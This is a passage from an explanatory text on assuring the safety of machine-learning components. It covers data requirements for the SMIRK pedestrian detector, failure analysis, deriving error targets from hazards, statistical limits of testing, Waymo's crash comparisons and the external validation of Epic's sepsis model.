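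Borg and colleagues wrote 20 data requirements under the four AMLAS headings. For relevance, every picture must show a road from a vehicle's viewpoint. For completeness, the data must include pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres. For balance, they must represent both sexes and different ages. For accuracy, the box around a pedestrian must enclose the whole person and be at most 10 percent larger than necessary in any dimension.

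The simulator offered eight human figures. Scripts made each figure cross the road from the left and from the right at four speeds, seven angles and ten distances, which gives 280 scenarios for each side. Each figure also walked along the road, towards the car and away from it, at four speeds and seven sideways positions, which adds 28 scenarios for each direction. The total is 616 scenarios per figure, or 4,928 for all eight. Another 100 scenarios used cones, cubes and other simple shapes.

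Borg and colleagues put each human figure in only one data set. The training data contained two men and a woman. A child, a construction worker and a businesswoman appeared only in the verification data, so the final test measured how the model handled people who were not in its training data. Engineers from a company that had not worked on the model led this test.

| Requirement | Limit | Pedestrian detector alone | With anomaly detector |
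|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The pedestrian detector alone made too many false detections. The anomaly detector solved that problem but also rejected real pedestrians, and the number of images with a missed pedestrian within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927. Preventing needless braking therefore reduced the safety margin against hitting people.

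The written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1 percent of five-image sequences. The complete component exceeded that limit, at 2.3 percent, but Borg and colleagues compared the result with a limit of 3 percent and counted the requirement as met.

The team tested the whole braking system in 25 pedestrian scenarios, chosen from 2,430 possible combinations so that every pair of values occurred at least once. SMIRK braked in all 25 and hit the pedestrian in two. In one of these, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, which left about one second to stop. In the other, the car had slowed from 11 to about 3 metres per second by the time it hit the pedestrian. The component recognised the pedestrian at the first opportunity both times, so better training data would not have prevented either collision.

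Borg and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation limits what their results mean for real cars. A simulated picture contains only what someone has put in it, so the pictures without pedestrians have hardly any variety, whereas a real road has dogs, bins and posters of people. SMIRK is good evidence that a team can carry out the method, but weak evidence that a detector trained this way would be safe on a street. Carrying out the method required 34 separate items of evidence even for this tiny ODD.

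### How poorly designed data misleads a model

SMIRK's detector learned from simulated pictures, so it would face a distribution shift if someone installed it in a real car. The National Academies committee calls this sim-to-real shift and lists it as one of three sources of distribution shift. Developers often accept the risk because dangerous scenarios are hard to record. Another source is a gap in coverage. For example, a model trained on clear photographs of stop signs has difficulty with signs in harsher conditions that are still inside the ODD. The third is a change in how often situations occur, as with the relocated hospital scanner. Adding simulated pictures may fill a gap in coverage but can also introduce sim-to-real shift, so developers need to know which problem they have.

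Label errors do damage even when the images are well chosen. A bounding box may be missing, misplaced or assigned the wrong class. The procedure for settling disagreements between labellers also matters. AMLAS cites a study by Krause and colleagues in which three retinal specialists labelled images of the eye. When the researchers replaced majority votes with labels the specialists had agreed on through adjudication, the same model's errors fell by 30 percent.

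A model can also learn a shortcut, which is a correlation that holds in the data but has no causal connection with the right answer. The National Academies committee describes a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence for a bear. Suppose 95 percent of the bear pictures and 5 percent of the dog pictures contain snow. A model that uses only the snow is 95 percent accurate and scores the same on a test set from the same source, but it misclassifies every dog in snow.

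Designers can break this correlation by photographing dogs in snow and bears on grass. SMIRK's developers found that they had to add cylinders to the training pictures before the model could distinguish pedestrians from simple shapes, probably because pedestrians had been almost the only objects on the road and the model could identify them by detecting any object there. Adding pictures in this way depends on someone anticipating the correlation. Testers can look for other correlations by changing a picture's background and checking whether the answer changes, or by using tools that show which parts of an image influenced the model. According to the National Academies, such tools still require a lot of manual work.

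### Failure analysis of the training process

Many of these problems begin at an identifiable step in development. Schmitt and colleagues, from the self-driving vehicle company Torc Robotics and the testing organisation TÜV Rheinland, therefore adapt a method that manufacturers use to examine production lines. In a process failure mode and effects analysis (process FMEA), a team lists how each step can go wrong and scores each failure for how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number and addresses the failures with the highest numbers first.

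The ML FMEA applies this to an 11-step pipeline that runs from requests for data to feedback after deployment. One failure it lists is data collection that takes so long that the seasons change. Suppose the shuttle's team has only summer pictures and scores this failure 9 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 8 for detection, on scales of 1 to 10. The risk priority number is 9 × 5 × 8 = 360. The team then requires pictures from every month and counts them automatically. Occurrence and detection both fall to 2, which lowers the number to 36. Severity stays at 9 because a missed pedestrian would be injured just as badly.

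Safety engineers already know the format, so it is a practical way for them to review a machine-learning team's work. But multiplying the scores can hide important differences. Scores of 10 × 2 × 3 and 2 × 5 × 6 both give 60, although only one of these failures is likely to kill someone. Some of the listed remedies are also weak. For badly chosen input features, the remedy is to document changes to the data, which helps people find the mistake later but does not prevent it. Schmitt and colleagues say they have yet to demonstrate the benefits in an applied example.

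### How car companies specify data

Interviews suggest that the car industry has no settled way to write data requirements. For *Automotive Perception Software Development*, Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues (2023) held seven group interviews in Sweden with 19 people from three carmakers, a supplier and a data-labelling company. They then discussed the findings at a workshop with 25 practitioners, five of whom had taken part in the interviews.

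One interviewee's team used Word documents to describe the quantity and distribution of the data. Another interviewee asked how to tell whether a data set contained enough children and enough variety among them, and Heyn and colleagues found no common measure for this. A supplier reported that customers asked it never to miss a pedestrian, which is impossible for a component that is right only most of the time.

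At one company, hundreds of people had interpreted the same labelling instructions differently, so one type of object had different labels in different pictures. The interviewees there considered this worse than boxes that were a few pixels out. The workshop participants also ranked consistency as the most pressing labelling problem, and none of them voted for pixel precision. Consistency led only narrowly, with five of the 31 votes (16 percent) against four for each of the runners-up.

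Specifications also changed during development, as teams trained a model, saw which inputs it was uncertain about and asked for more data like them. Heyn and colleagues advise companies to accept that a data specification can only emerge in this way. This fits awkwardly with the V-model, which begins with finished requirements, but a team can still finalize the requirements before anyone tests the trained model on the verification data.

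Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023), in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, found similar difficulties, including how to specify rare cases. They also interviewed 19 people at five companies, probably in the same interviews, so their findings are probably not independent confirmation. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023) draws on ten interviews in the car and telecommunications industries and identifies 17 underlying challenges. These small samples of people describing their own work show that the difficulty exists, but not how common it is across the industry.

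### Would enough data make design unnecessary?

Some developers would rather collect an enormous and varied data set than list dimensions by hand. A good argument for this is that a large fleet of cars records whatever happens, including things nobody would have thought to list. If pedestrians can be defined only by example, more examples ought to help. Dietterich also reports that large vision models have greatly improved the detection of unfamiliar objects.

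Rare situations are the first difficulty. Suppose one street picture in ten million shows a person carrying a large mirror. A fleet that collects 100 million pictures will have about ten such examples, which barely affect the average loss in training. The fleet would need ten billion pictures to get a thousand examples, while a team with a mirror and a closed street could stage that many in a few days.

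Collecting more data from the same sources does not remove shortcuts either. If photographers usually find bears in snow, ten times as many photographs will contain ten times as many bears in snow. The National Academies committee notes, in discussing novelty detection, that even very diverse training data may not vary in every way that matters. Salay and colleagues doubted in 2017 that larger or better training sets alone could achieve the error rates needed at high integrity levels. Their prediction deserves less weight than the arithmetic above because models have improved a great deal since then.

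The harder problem for this position is verifying the result. A developer who says that a huge data set covers heavy rain at dusk has to count the pictures that show it, which means naming those conditions and labeling the pictures for them. A large training set does not remove the need for designed verification data, because without such data nobody can tell which scenarios the model handles badly. Broad collection may well replace much of the hand-designed training data, however. The committee's preference for designed training sets rests on reasoning about how statistical learning works, not on an experiment that compares the two approaches.

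## Deriving an accuracy target from a hazard

How much training data a component needs depends on how often it may be wrong. The National Academies committee uses two figures to show how far apart the two communities are on acceptable error. It reports that the best computer vision algorithm correctly classifies 97.0 percent of images on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. A common requirement for a safety-critical system is an error rate of one in a billion, or 99.9999999 percent accuracy.

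### What the comparison shows

The 97 percent is a rate per image, whereas the one in a billion that aviation authorities usually state is a rate per flight hour and covers only failures that could kill several people. A camera taking ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour, so a 3 percent error rate would mean 1,080 wrong answers an hour. Most of these would harm nobody. Mistaking one breed of dog for another counts as an error on ImageNet, but a car has to brake for either breed. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, counts an unwanted outcome as a harm only if its severity exceeds some threshold, and points out that the same error may be harmful in one situation and not in another.

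The 97 percent figure is also a strange choice. It comes from Tan and Le's *EfficientNet* (2019), so it was already five years old at the end of 2024, when the committee's account stops. It also measures how often the right label was among the model's five best guesses. A braking system has to act on a single answer, and the same model's top guess was right 84.3 percent of the time.

The comparison therefore gives an idea of the scale of the problem, but it doesn't measure how far a learned component falls short in a real system. From 3 in 100 to one in a billion is a factor of 30 million. If the error rate fell with the square root of the amount of training data, which is plausible, closing that gap would take about 900 trillion times as much data. The committee concludes that engineers have to design systems that reach the required rate even though their learned components cannot. To do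 that, they need to know how high an error rate the component can be allowed.

### How severity sets a tolerable rate

In aviation, the calculation starts from the severity of a failure. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on certifying airliners, gives a tolerable failure rate for each class of severity.

| Severity | Effect on passengers | Highest average probability per flight hour |
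|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort | About 10⁻³ |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number | About 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ |

Engineers call such an upper limit a quantitative safety objective. The strictest one goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British Civil Aviation Authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and estimated that the design of aircraft systems accounted for a tenth of them. Adding up every hazard to check the total was impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred ways for its systems to cause a catastrophe, and gave each an equal share:

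10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹

One in a billion is therefore a rough share of a risk budget, and it applies to each kind of failure separately. The FAA does not accept the number alone as proof. A design that meets it on paper still falls short if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The rules also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, so even a learned component that was wrong only once in a billion hours could not be an airliner's sole protection against one.

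### A braking alert for taxiing aircraft

In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Ganesh Pai of NASA's Ames Research Center carries out the whole derivation for one component, a neural network in an emergency braking system for aircraft on the ground. The network detects "No Entry" signs in images from a forward-facing camera, and a controller then warns the pilots that they are approaching a restricted area. The system can also brake by itself, but Pai leaves that function out.

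Pilots watch for the signs themselves, and the alert is a backup in case something distracts them. A malfunction of the alert is therefore a minor failure, with an objective of a maximum probability of one in a thousand per flight hour.

Engineers next work out how much of the tolerable failure rate the learned component may account for. They use a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the failure and works down through everything that could cause it. Where any one of several causes is enough, their probabilities very nearly add up if they are small, so engineers can divide the tolerable rate between them. Where several causes must occur together, their probabilities multiply, provided the causes are independent. In this system, the alert can malfunction because the cockpit warning system, the controller or other hardware fails, or because the learned component misses a sign.

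Pai takes the target from an earlier safety assessment of the same system, which allows the learned component 4 failures in 10,000 flights. That is a tenth of the total, since one in a thousand per hour comes to 4 in 1,000 over an average four-hour flight. An average flight passes two of the signs, so Pai halves the component's figure to 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation.

The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second, and the system must detect the sign from at most 85 metres away. A pilot takes three seconds to react, during which the aircraft covers 46 metres, and braking takes another 20. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. The network analyses twelve images in this window, and simple software confirms a sign if at least six of them contain a detection, so the network does not have to detect the sign in any particular image.

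The component therefore misses the sign when seven or more images fail. If *p* is the chance of a miss in one image, and the misses are independent, the chance of missing the sign is

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the twelve images fail. The result reaches 2 in 10,000 when *p* is about 12.4 percent. Pai sets the requirement at 10 percent to leave a margin. Testers would need at least 26,393 independent samples to check that limit, according to a deliberately pessimistic formula. A component that may miss only 2 signs in 10,000 can therefore use a network that misses one image in ten, an error rate that ordinary training can easily achieve.

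A threshold of five detections would allow a higher miss rate, up to about 17.7 percent, but it would make false alarms more common. Suppose the network wrongly reports a sign in 10 percent of images of an empty taxiway, again independently. About 5 windows in 10,000 would then produce a false alarm with a threshold of six, compared with about 43 with a threshold of five. Pai's requirements cover only missed signs, so a network that reported a sign in every image would satisfy all of them. Pai acknowledges that this omission makes the requirements too optimistic.

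### If the misses are not independent

Twelve images taken within about a second show nearly the same scene. If low sun hides the sign in one, it probably hides it in the next. The table below illustrates this with invented conditions, not data from the braking system. In every row the network misses 10 percent of images on average, and the software needs six detections out of twelve.

| How the misses occur | Signs missed |
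|---|---|
| Each image fails independently | 5 in 100,000 |
| One sign in ten stands against low sun, where the network misses half the images; elsewhere it misses 5.6 percent | 4 in 100 |
| All twelve images succeed or fail together | 1 in 10 |

The first row is four times better than the objective and the last is 500 times worse, but a test that scored images one at a time would give both the same result. The middle row is the most realistic and is nearly as bad as the last.

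Assuming independence also makes strict objectives look easy to meet. If the alert's failure were major instead of minor, the objective would be a hundred times stricter, but the formula would lower the limit per image only from 12.4 to about 6 percent. An engineer should suspect the assumption when such a small change appears to make the system a hundred times safer.

Pai admits that the images are not independent, but argues that the independence assumption serves only to set the requirements, which testers must then check on realistic, correlated sequences. This argument works for the top-level requirement that the component miss fewer than 2 signs in 10,000, because testers can measure that rate without assuming anything about single images. It does not justify the 10 percent limit per image, because a network can meet that limit while the component still fails badly. The per-image limit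 is a useful goal for the people who train the network, but the evidence for safety has to come from testing whole approaches to a sign.

### Can software have a failure probability?

Many safety engineers would object to an earlier step in the calculation, which is giving software a failure probability at all. Brakes wear out, and a large number of them fail at some average rate, but a program does not wear out and does the same thing every time it gets the same input. On this view, a program either contains a mistake or does not, and the engineers' job is to find and correct any mistake. Aviation software guidelines therefore deliberately use integrity levels instead of failure probabilities, and the recommended practice for fault trees leaves out software errors.

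A trained model that has stopped learning is just as deterministic as any other program. Pai's reply is that the inputs are random even though the model is not. Its probability of failure is the total probability of all the inputs that it gets wrong:

P(failure) = sum of P(x) over every input x for which the model's answer is wrong

If a network misses every sign that has the sun directly behind it and no others, and 3 percent of signs appear that way, its failure probability is 3 percent.

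The reply is sound, but it would apply equally to hand-written software. In practice, however, a programmer who finds a bug can remove it, and then has little reason to estimate how often it would have caused a failure. A model's developers know that errors remain but cannot list them, so the best they can do is estimate how often they occur. Like any accuracy figure, this estimate holds only for a stated operational design domain and mix of inputs.

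### From a target to a data budget

A target derived from a fault tree may not be achievable. Developers can judge what is feasible from a learning curve, which plots a model's error against the amount of training data. The National Academies committee recommends drawing the curve from the trial data for each scenario and extending it to estimate how much data the target requires. If that much data is too expensive, designers can accept a higher error rate and spend the money on protection elsewhere in the system. For the braking alert, for example, slower taxiing would give the network more images of each sign.

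Learning curves often follow a power law with a floor:

error(n) = c + a · n⁻ᵇ

Here *n* is the number of training examples, *c* is the floor, and *a* and *b* depend on the task and the model. Suppose trials with a sign detector give *c* = 4 percent, *a* = 12 and *b* = ½.

| Training images | Error that more data removes | Floor | Total miss rate per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 12% | 4% | 16% |
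| 40,000 | 6% | 4% | 10% |
| 160,000 | 3% | 4% | 7% |
| 640,000 | 1.5% | 4% | 5.5% |

Halving the part of the rate that more data can remove takes four times as many images. The 10 percent target requires 40,000 images, a 6 percent target would require 360,000, and no number of images would bring the rate down to 4 percent.

Rare situations are one reason for this slow decline. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) treats learning as mastering separate situations one by one. If there are *K* equally common situations, the share not yet mastered after *D* examples is e^(−D/K). With a thousand situations, 37 percent remain after 1,000 examples and less than 1 percent after 5,000. If a few situations are common and a long tail of others is rare, the decline follows a power law instead, because the model masters the common ones early but seldom sees examples of the rest.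 This is a simplified model, but it supports the case for designed data, because a team that stages rare situations until they are as frequent as common ones moves its curve towards the faster, exponential decline.

The committee separates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from too little data, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from sensor noise, labelling mistakes and things that no sensor recorded. If the curve is still improving, more data will help. Once it has levelled off, developers need other ways to reduce the error. Better cameras or more careful labelling may lower the floor, so calling error "irreducible" usually means only that more data of the same kind will not reduce it. Some error is permanent, since no camera on a vehicle can see round a corner. The curve can also level off early because the model is too small, in which case developers need a larger one.

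### When the curve misleads

*The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) reports that researchers already extrapolate learning curves to plan data collection in medicine and machine translation. Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) provides good evidence that driving models also improve predictably. Using about 500,000 hours of driving, it found that performance improved as a power law of training compute. But even a curve that predicts accuracy well can give a poor estimate of how much data is needed to reach a target accuracy.

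Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, tested this on ImageNet, where their model needed 900,000 images to reach 67 percent accuracy. They fitted four types of curve to results from up to 600,000 images. The curves predicted the accuracy at 900,000 images to within 1 to 6 percentage points, but their estimates of the number of images needed were off by 120,000 to 310,000. Curves fitted to only 125,000 images had much larger errors.

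The reason is that a learning curve is nearly flat near the target. If the floor in the sign example were 5 percent rather than 4, reaching the 6 percent target would take 1.44 million images instead of 360,000. An error of one percentage point in the floor quadruples the number of images needed. Mahmood and colleagues advise developers to plan for up to five rounds of collection, refit the curve after each one, and add a correction learned from earlier projects. They also found that each type of curve tends to err in one direction, so fitting several gives a rough upper and lower bound.

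Some curves do not have the assumed shape. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, examined learning curves for 24 methods on 265 data sets and found that about 14 percent were significantly ill-behaved. In some, the error rose as the data grew, and in others it dropped suddenly after a long plateau. Their data sets were tables of numbers and categories, mostly much smaller than those used for vision, so the 14 percent may not hold for camera images. The finding is still a reason to measure the last part of the curve before relying on it in a safety argument.

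### Why one average is not enough

So far the target has been a single miss rate, but a miss can be far more dangerous in one scenario than in another. The table below compares two imaginary pedestrian detectors for the driverless shuttle over a million encounters. We assume that one in 1,000 misses of an adult in daylight causes an injury, because the detector usually finds the person in a later image, and that one in five misses causes an injury when a child steps out from behind a parked van at dusk.

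| | Adult in daylight | Child at dusk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 990,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Misses, detector A | 4,950 (0.5%) | 4,000 (40%) | 8,950 (0.9%) |
| Misses, detector B | 9,900 (1%) | 500 (5%) | 10,400 (1.0%) |
| Injuries, detector A | 5 | 800 | 805 |
| Injuries, detector B | 10 | 100 | 110 |

Detector A would injure seven times as many people as the other detector, even though its average accuracy is higher, at 99.1 percent against 99.0, and it would rank first in an ordinary comparison.

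Engineers can avoid this by setting a target for each scenario. Suppose society tolerates 20 injuries per million encounters and the designers allow ten to each scenario. The highest acceptable miss rate is then

miss rate = tolerable injuries / (encounters × chance that a miss injures)

This gives 10 / (990,000 × 0.001), or about 1 percent, in daylight, and 10 / (10,000 × 0.2), or 0.5 percent, at dusk. Detector B just meets the daylight target but misses the dusk target by a factor of ten, so the developers know to focus on dusk.

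Ordinary training works against such targets because it minimises the average loss. Cost-sensitive learning, which the National Academies committee suggests as a remedy, multiplies the penalty for each example by a weight that reflects the harm an error could do. With the figures above, a miss at dusk is 200 times as likely to injure someone, so each dusk picture gets a weight of 200. In a training set with the same mix as the table, 10,000 dusk pictures then count as much as two million daylight ones, and the model can no longer reach a low average loss while performing badly at dusk. The weights shift training towards avoiding the more harmful errors but do not guarantee any particular error rate, so developers still have to measure it in each scenario.

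Average error is an even weaker guide when a system makes few decisions. Varshney observes that if doctors use a diagnostic model on only a few patients, the largest error matters more than the average error, because those patients may all belong to a group for which the model works badly.

Weights also cannot replace missing data. If the training set has ten pictures of children at dusk, a weight of 200 mainly encourages the model to memorise those ten. Developers need a separate estimate of how much data the rare scenario requires, and that estimate is the hardest to make. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) plotted separate learning curves for different manoeuvres, using 16 to 8,192 hours of driving. Lane changes made up 3 percent of the data, which is about half an hour in the smallest set. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*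 (2026) found clear power laws for most manoeuvres, but the results for reversing varied widely because the data contained so few cases. Developers may therefore have to stage a rare scenario many times before they can estimate how much data it needs.

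## What testing and formal proof can show about a trained model

Once engineers have set an error limit for a learned component, they need evidence that the component meets it. They can run the component many times and count the failures, or try to prove mathematically that certain failures cannot happen. Testing works for moderate limits but takes far too long for the strictest ones. Proof requires writing the desired property as a formula, which isn't possible for most of what a camera-based model has to do.

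### The rule of three

Suppose a component fails with probability *p* in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean result doesn't show that *p* is zero, because a rare failure may simply not have come up. By the usual convention, testers reject any value of *p* that would have made such a clean result less than 5 percent likely. The largest value they cannot reject satisfies

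(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, testers who see no failures in *n* trials can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The braking alert for taxiing aircraft is allowed to miss at most 2 signs in 10,000, so its testers need 3/0.0002 = 15,000 approaches to a sign without a miss. If the alert misses one sign during the test, the 3 becomes 4.74 and they need about 23,700 approaches, which an airline could collect.

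For equipment that runs continuously, testers count hours instead of trials. Showing that it meets a limit of one failure in a billion hours requires three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one aircraft. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would still need about 340 years.

The rule also assumes that the trials resemble service conditions and that the component stays the same throughout. Fifteen thousand approaches at one sunny airport provide little evidence of how the component will perform in fog.

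### Attempts to get round the arithmetic

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined possible shortcuts in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). One was to have separate teams write versions of the same program and have the versions vote on each output. If two versions fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But programs written by separate teams had failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. Butler and Finelli pointed out that confirming independence at such low failure rates takes as much testing as measuring the whole system directly.

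Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked what a clean record says about the future. If an observer starts with no view about the failure rate and then sees *t* hours without a failure, the chance of another *s* hours without one is

P(no failure in the next s hours) = t / (t + s)

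After 10,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 10,000 is therefore one half. Claiming a much higher chance requires strong evidence of other kinds, such as experience with similar systems or a mathematical proof. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence could make up the difference for a limit of one in a billion. They were writing about conventional software, but the arithmetic does not depend on how developers made the program.

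Cars have a less strict benchmark. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, which the same fleet would need 400 years to drive. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving before selling the cars.

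### What Waymo's fleet has shown

Waymo reports that its commercial fleet had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas by June 2026, almost exactly the first of those distances.

Waymo compares its crash rate with that of human drivers in the same areas. Its own crash data come from the reports it must file with the federal road safety agency, and the human rate comes from police records and mileage estimates. Both rates include crashes regardless of fault. The human rate leaves out motorways and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

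The counts in the table are calculated from Waymo's published percentages. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals based on those counts and do not include uncertainty in the human benchmark.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
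| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79 to 85% |

Chance cannot explain differences this large. A biased comparison could in principle, and the adjustment for unreported crashes is an obvious possible source of bias. Without it, the injury-crash rate for human drivers falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, but Waymo's rate of 0.67 is still 74 percent lower. The other two rows of the table don't use this adjustment.

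The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, has done its own comparison, covering about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read each crash report and kept only the crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a crash rate 68 percent below that of human drivers, and 81 percent below for crashes with injuries. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) lists the underlying rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The IIHS injury figure is close to Waymo's own, which makes a serious error in Waymo's method less likely, although both analyses rely on mileage that Waymo supplied.

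The institute criticizes the federal data because companies must report crashes but not miles driven. Only Waymo volunteers its mileage, so nobody outside the other companies can calculate their crash rates. Waymo's record is therefore not evidence about a competitor's safety.

The result also depends on which human drivers are in the benchmark, and this one includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo argues that this is the right benchmark for measuring its effect on today's roads, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. A city deciding between robotaxis and professional taxi drivers would want a different benchmark, but Waymo has found no public data for one. The comparison also includes little or no driving in snow, and analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

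The reduction varied by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles where human drivers would have had 404. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes where human drivers would have had 169, a much smaller reduction.

### Deaths, new cities and new software

These miles are enough to settle the question for injuries, including serious ones, on the streets where Waymo operates, but not for deaths. At Kalra and Paddock's rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, and even a record of no deaths would be only just distinguishable from that.

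In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a row of waiting vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. If crashes caused by others count, Waymo's record includes a fatal crash, and the required distance rises from 275 million to about 435 million miles. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to test for a difference in deaths, and it does not publish a separate figure for them. Far fewer serious injuries make fewer deaths likely, since the two share causes such as speeding and drunk driving. But a system could avoid common crashes and still have a rare fault that causes fatal ones.

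Crash data from one city is weaker evidence of safety in a new one because both the driving and the human benchmark change. The human rate of serious crashes is 0.10 per million miles in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco. In Atlanta, Waymo has driven 8.6 million miles without a serious crash, which counts as a 100 percent reduction. By the rule of three, its true rate could still be as high as 3/8.6, or 0.35 per million miles, above the human rate of 0.22. In Los Angeles, 67 million miles without a serious crash limit the rate to 0.045, well below the human rate of 0.15.

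New software raises a similar problem, because most of Waymo's results pool all the driverless miles to date. Suppose a faulty release made the cars twice as dangerous as human drivers for the latest three million miles. It would cause one or two serious crashes, and the overall reduction would fall only from 95 to about 93 percent. To show from road data alone that a release causes fewer serious crashes than human drivers, Waymo would need about 14 million miles on that release without one. Waymo acknowledges that splitting its data by release would leave too little statistical power, and it relies on other methods to approve each release before it goes on the road. (A later section deals with evidence after an update.)

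### Staged and simulated tests

Developers can avoid a great deal of driving by choosing which situations to test. The driverless shuttle's detector must miss no more than 0.5 percent of children who step out from behind a parked van at dusk. By the rule of three, 600 staged encounters without a miss would show this with 95 percent confidence. In ordinary service, only one encounter in a hundred is of this kind, so the shuttle would need about 60,000 encounters to include 600 of them.

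This kind of scenario-based testing assumes that the staged encounters vary as real ones do, that the list of scenarios includes every dangerous situation, and that developers know how often each scenario occurs. Any error in those frequencies directly affects the calculated risk.

Each test in a simulator costs almost nothing, and developers can test crashes that would be unethical to stage. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced each driver in turn with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver.

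Simulation results assume that the model handles simulated sensor data as it would real data, that simulated brakes and tyres behave like real ones, and that simulated people react as real people would. The last assumption is hard to satisfy even with a recording of a real crash, because once the software does something different from the original driver, the recording no longer shows what the other driver would have done.

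These gaps limit what a large number of simulated miles can prove. If testers run the same scenarios in the simulator and on a track, then

P(failure on the track) ≤ P(failure in the simulator) + P(the two disagree)

A million simulated runs without a failure make the first term on the right tiny. But if the testers have compared only 200 runs with the track, and the two agreed every time, the second term could still be 3/200, or 1.5 percent. Another million simulations would not reduce it. To support a stricter claim, the testers would need more real tests or other evidence that the simulator is accurate.

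Simulation can meet a lower standard when developers use it to find faults. If the software hits a simulated cyclist, engineers can stage the same situation on a track to see whether the fault is real. According to the National Academies committee, the bigger shortage is in methods for evaluating a complete system in its surroundings. Machine-learning researchers mostly evaluate the model alone, and the committee found little in research or standards about testing after integration and during operation.

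### A sepsis model in another hospital

In medicine, external validation means testing a model on patients from a hospital that did not supply its training data. A 2021 example showed how much performance can drop.

Epic, a company that sells medical records software, supplied hundreds of US hospitals with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than one without it, so random guessing would get 0.5. Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and measured an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they used, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67 percent. It raised alerts for 18 percent of all stays, and only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

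Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model before using it, as a hospital should. A different threshold would have changed the number of misses and false alarms, but not the AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. In 2022 Epic revised the model to use a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and to depend less on doctors' orders for antibiotics. It also advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it.

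The antibiotic orders point to a fault that more tests of the same kind would not expose. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a model can score well by detecting the doctor's suspicion. In a later Michigan study of the original model, Fahad Kamran and colleagues (2024) found an AUC of 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. A prediction that arrives after the diagnosis doesn't help the patient, so a test has to score the predictions made while treatment could still change.

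### What a proof about a network covers

All of these tests sample a few inputs and leave the rest unchecked. Formal verification of a neural network covers every input in a stated region, including those that no tester would ever try. The claim has the form

for every input x in region X, the output f(x) lies in the set Y

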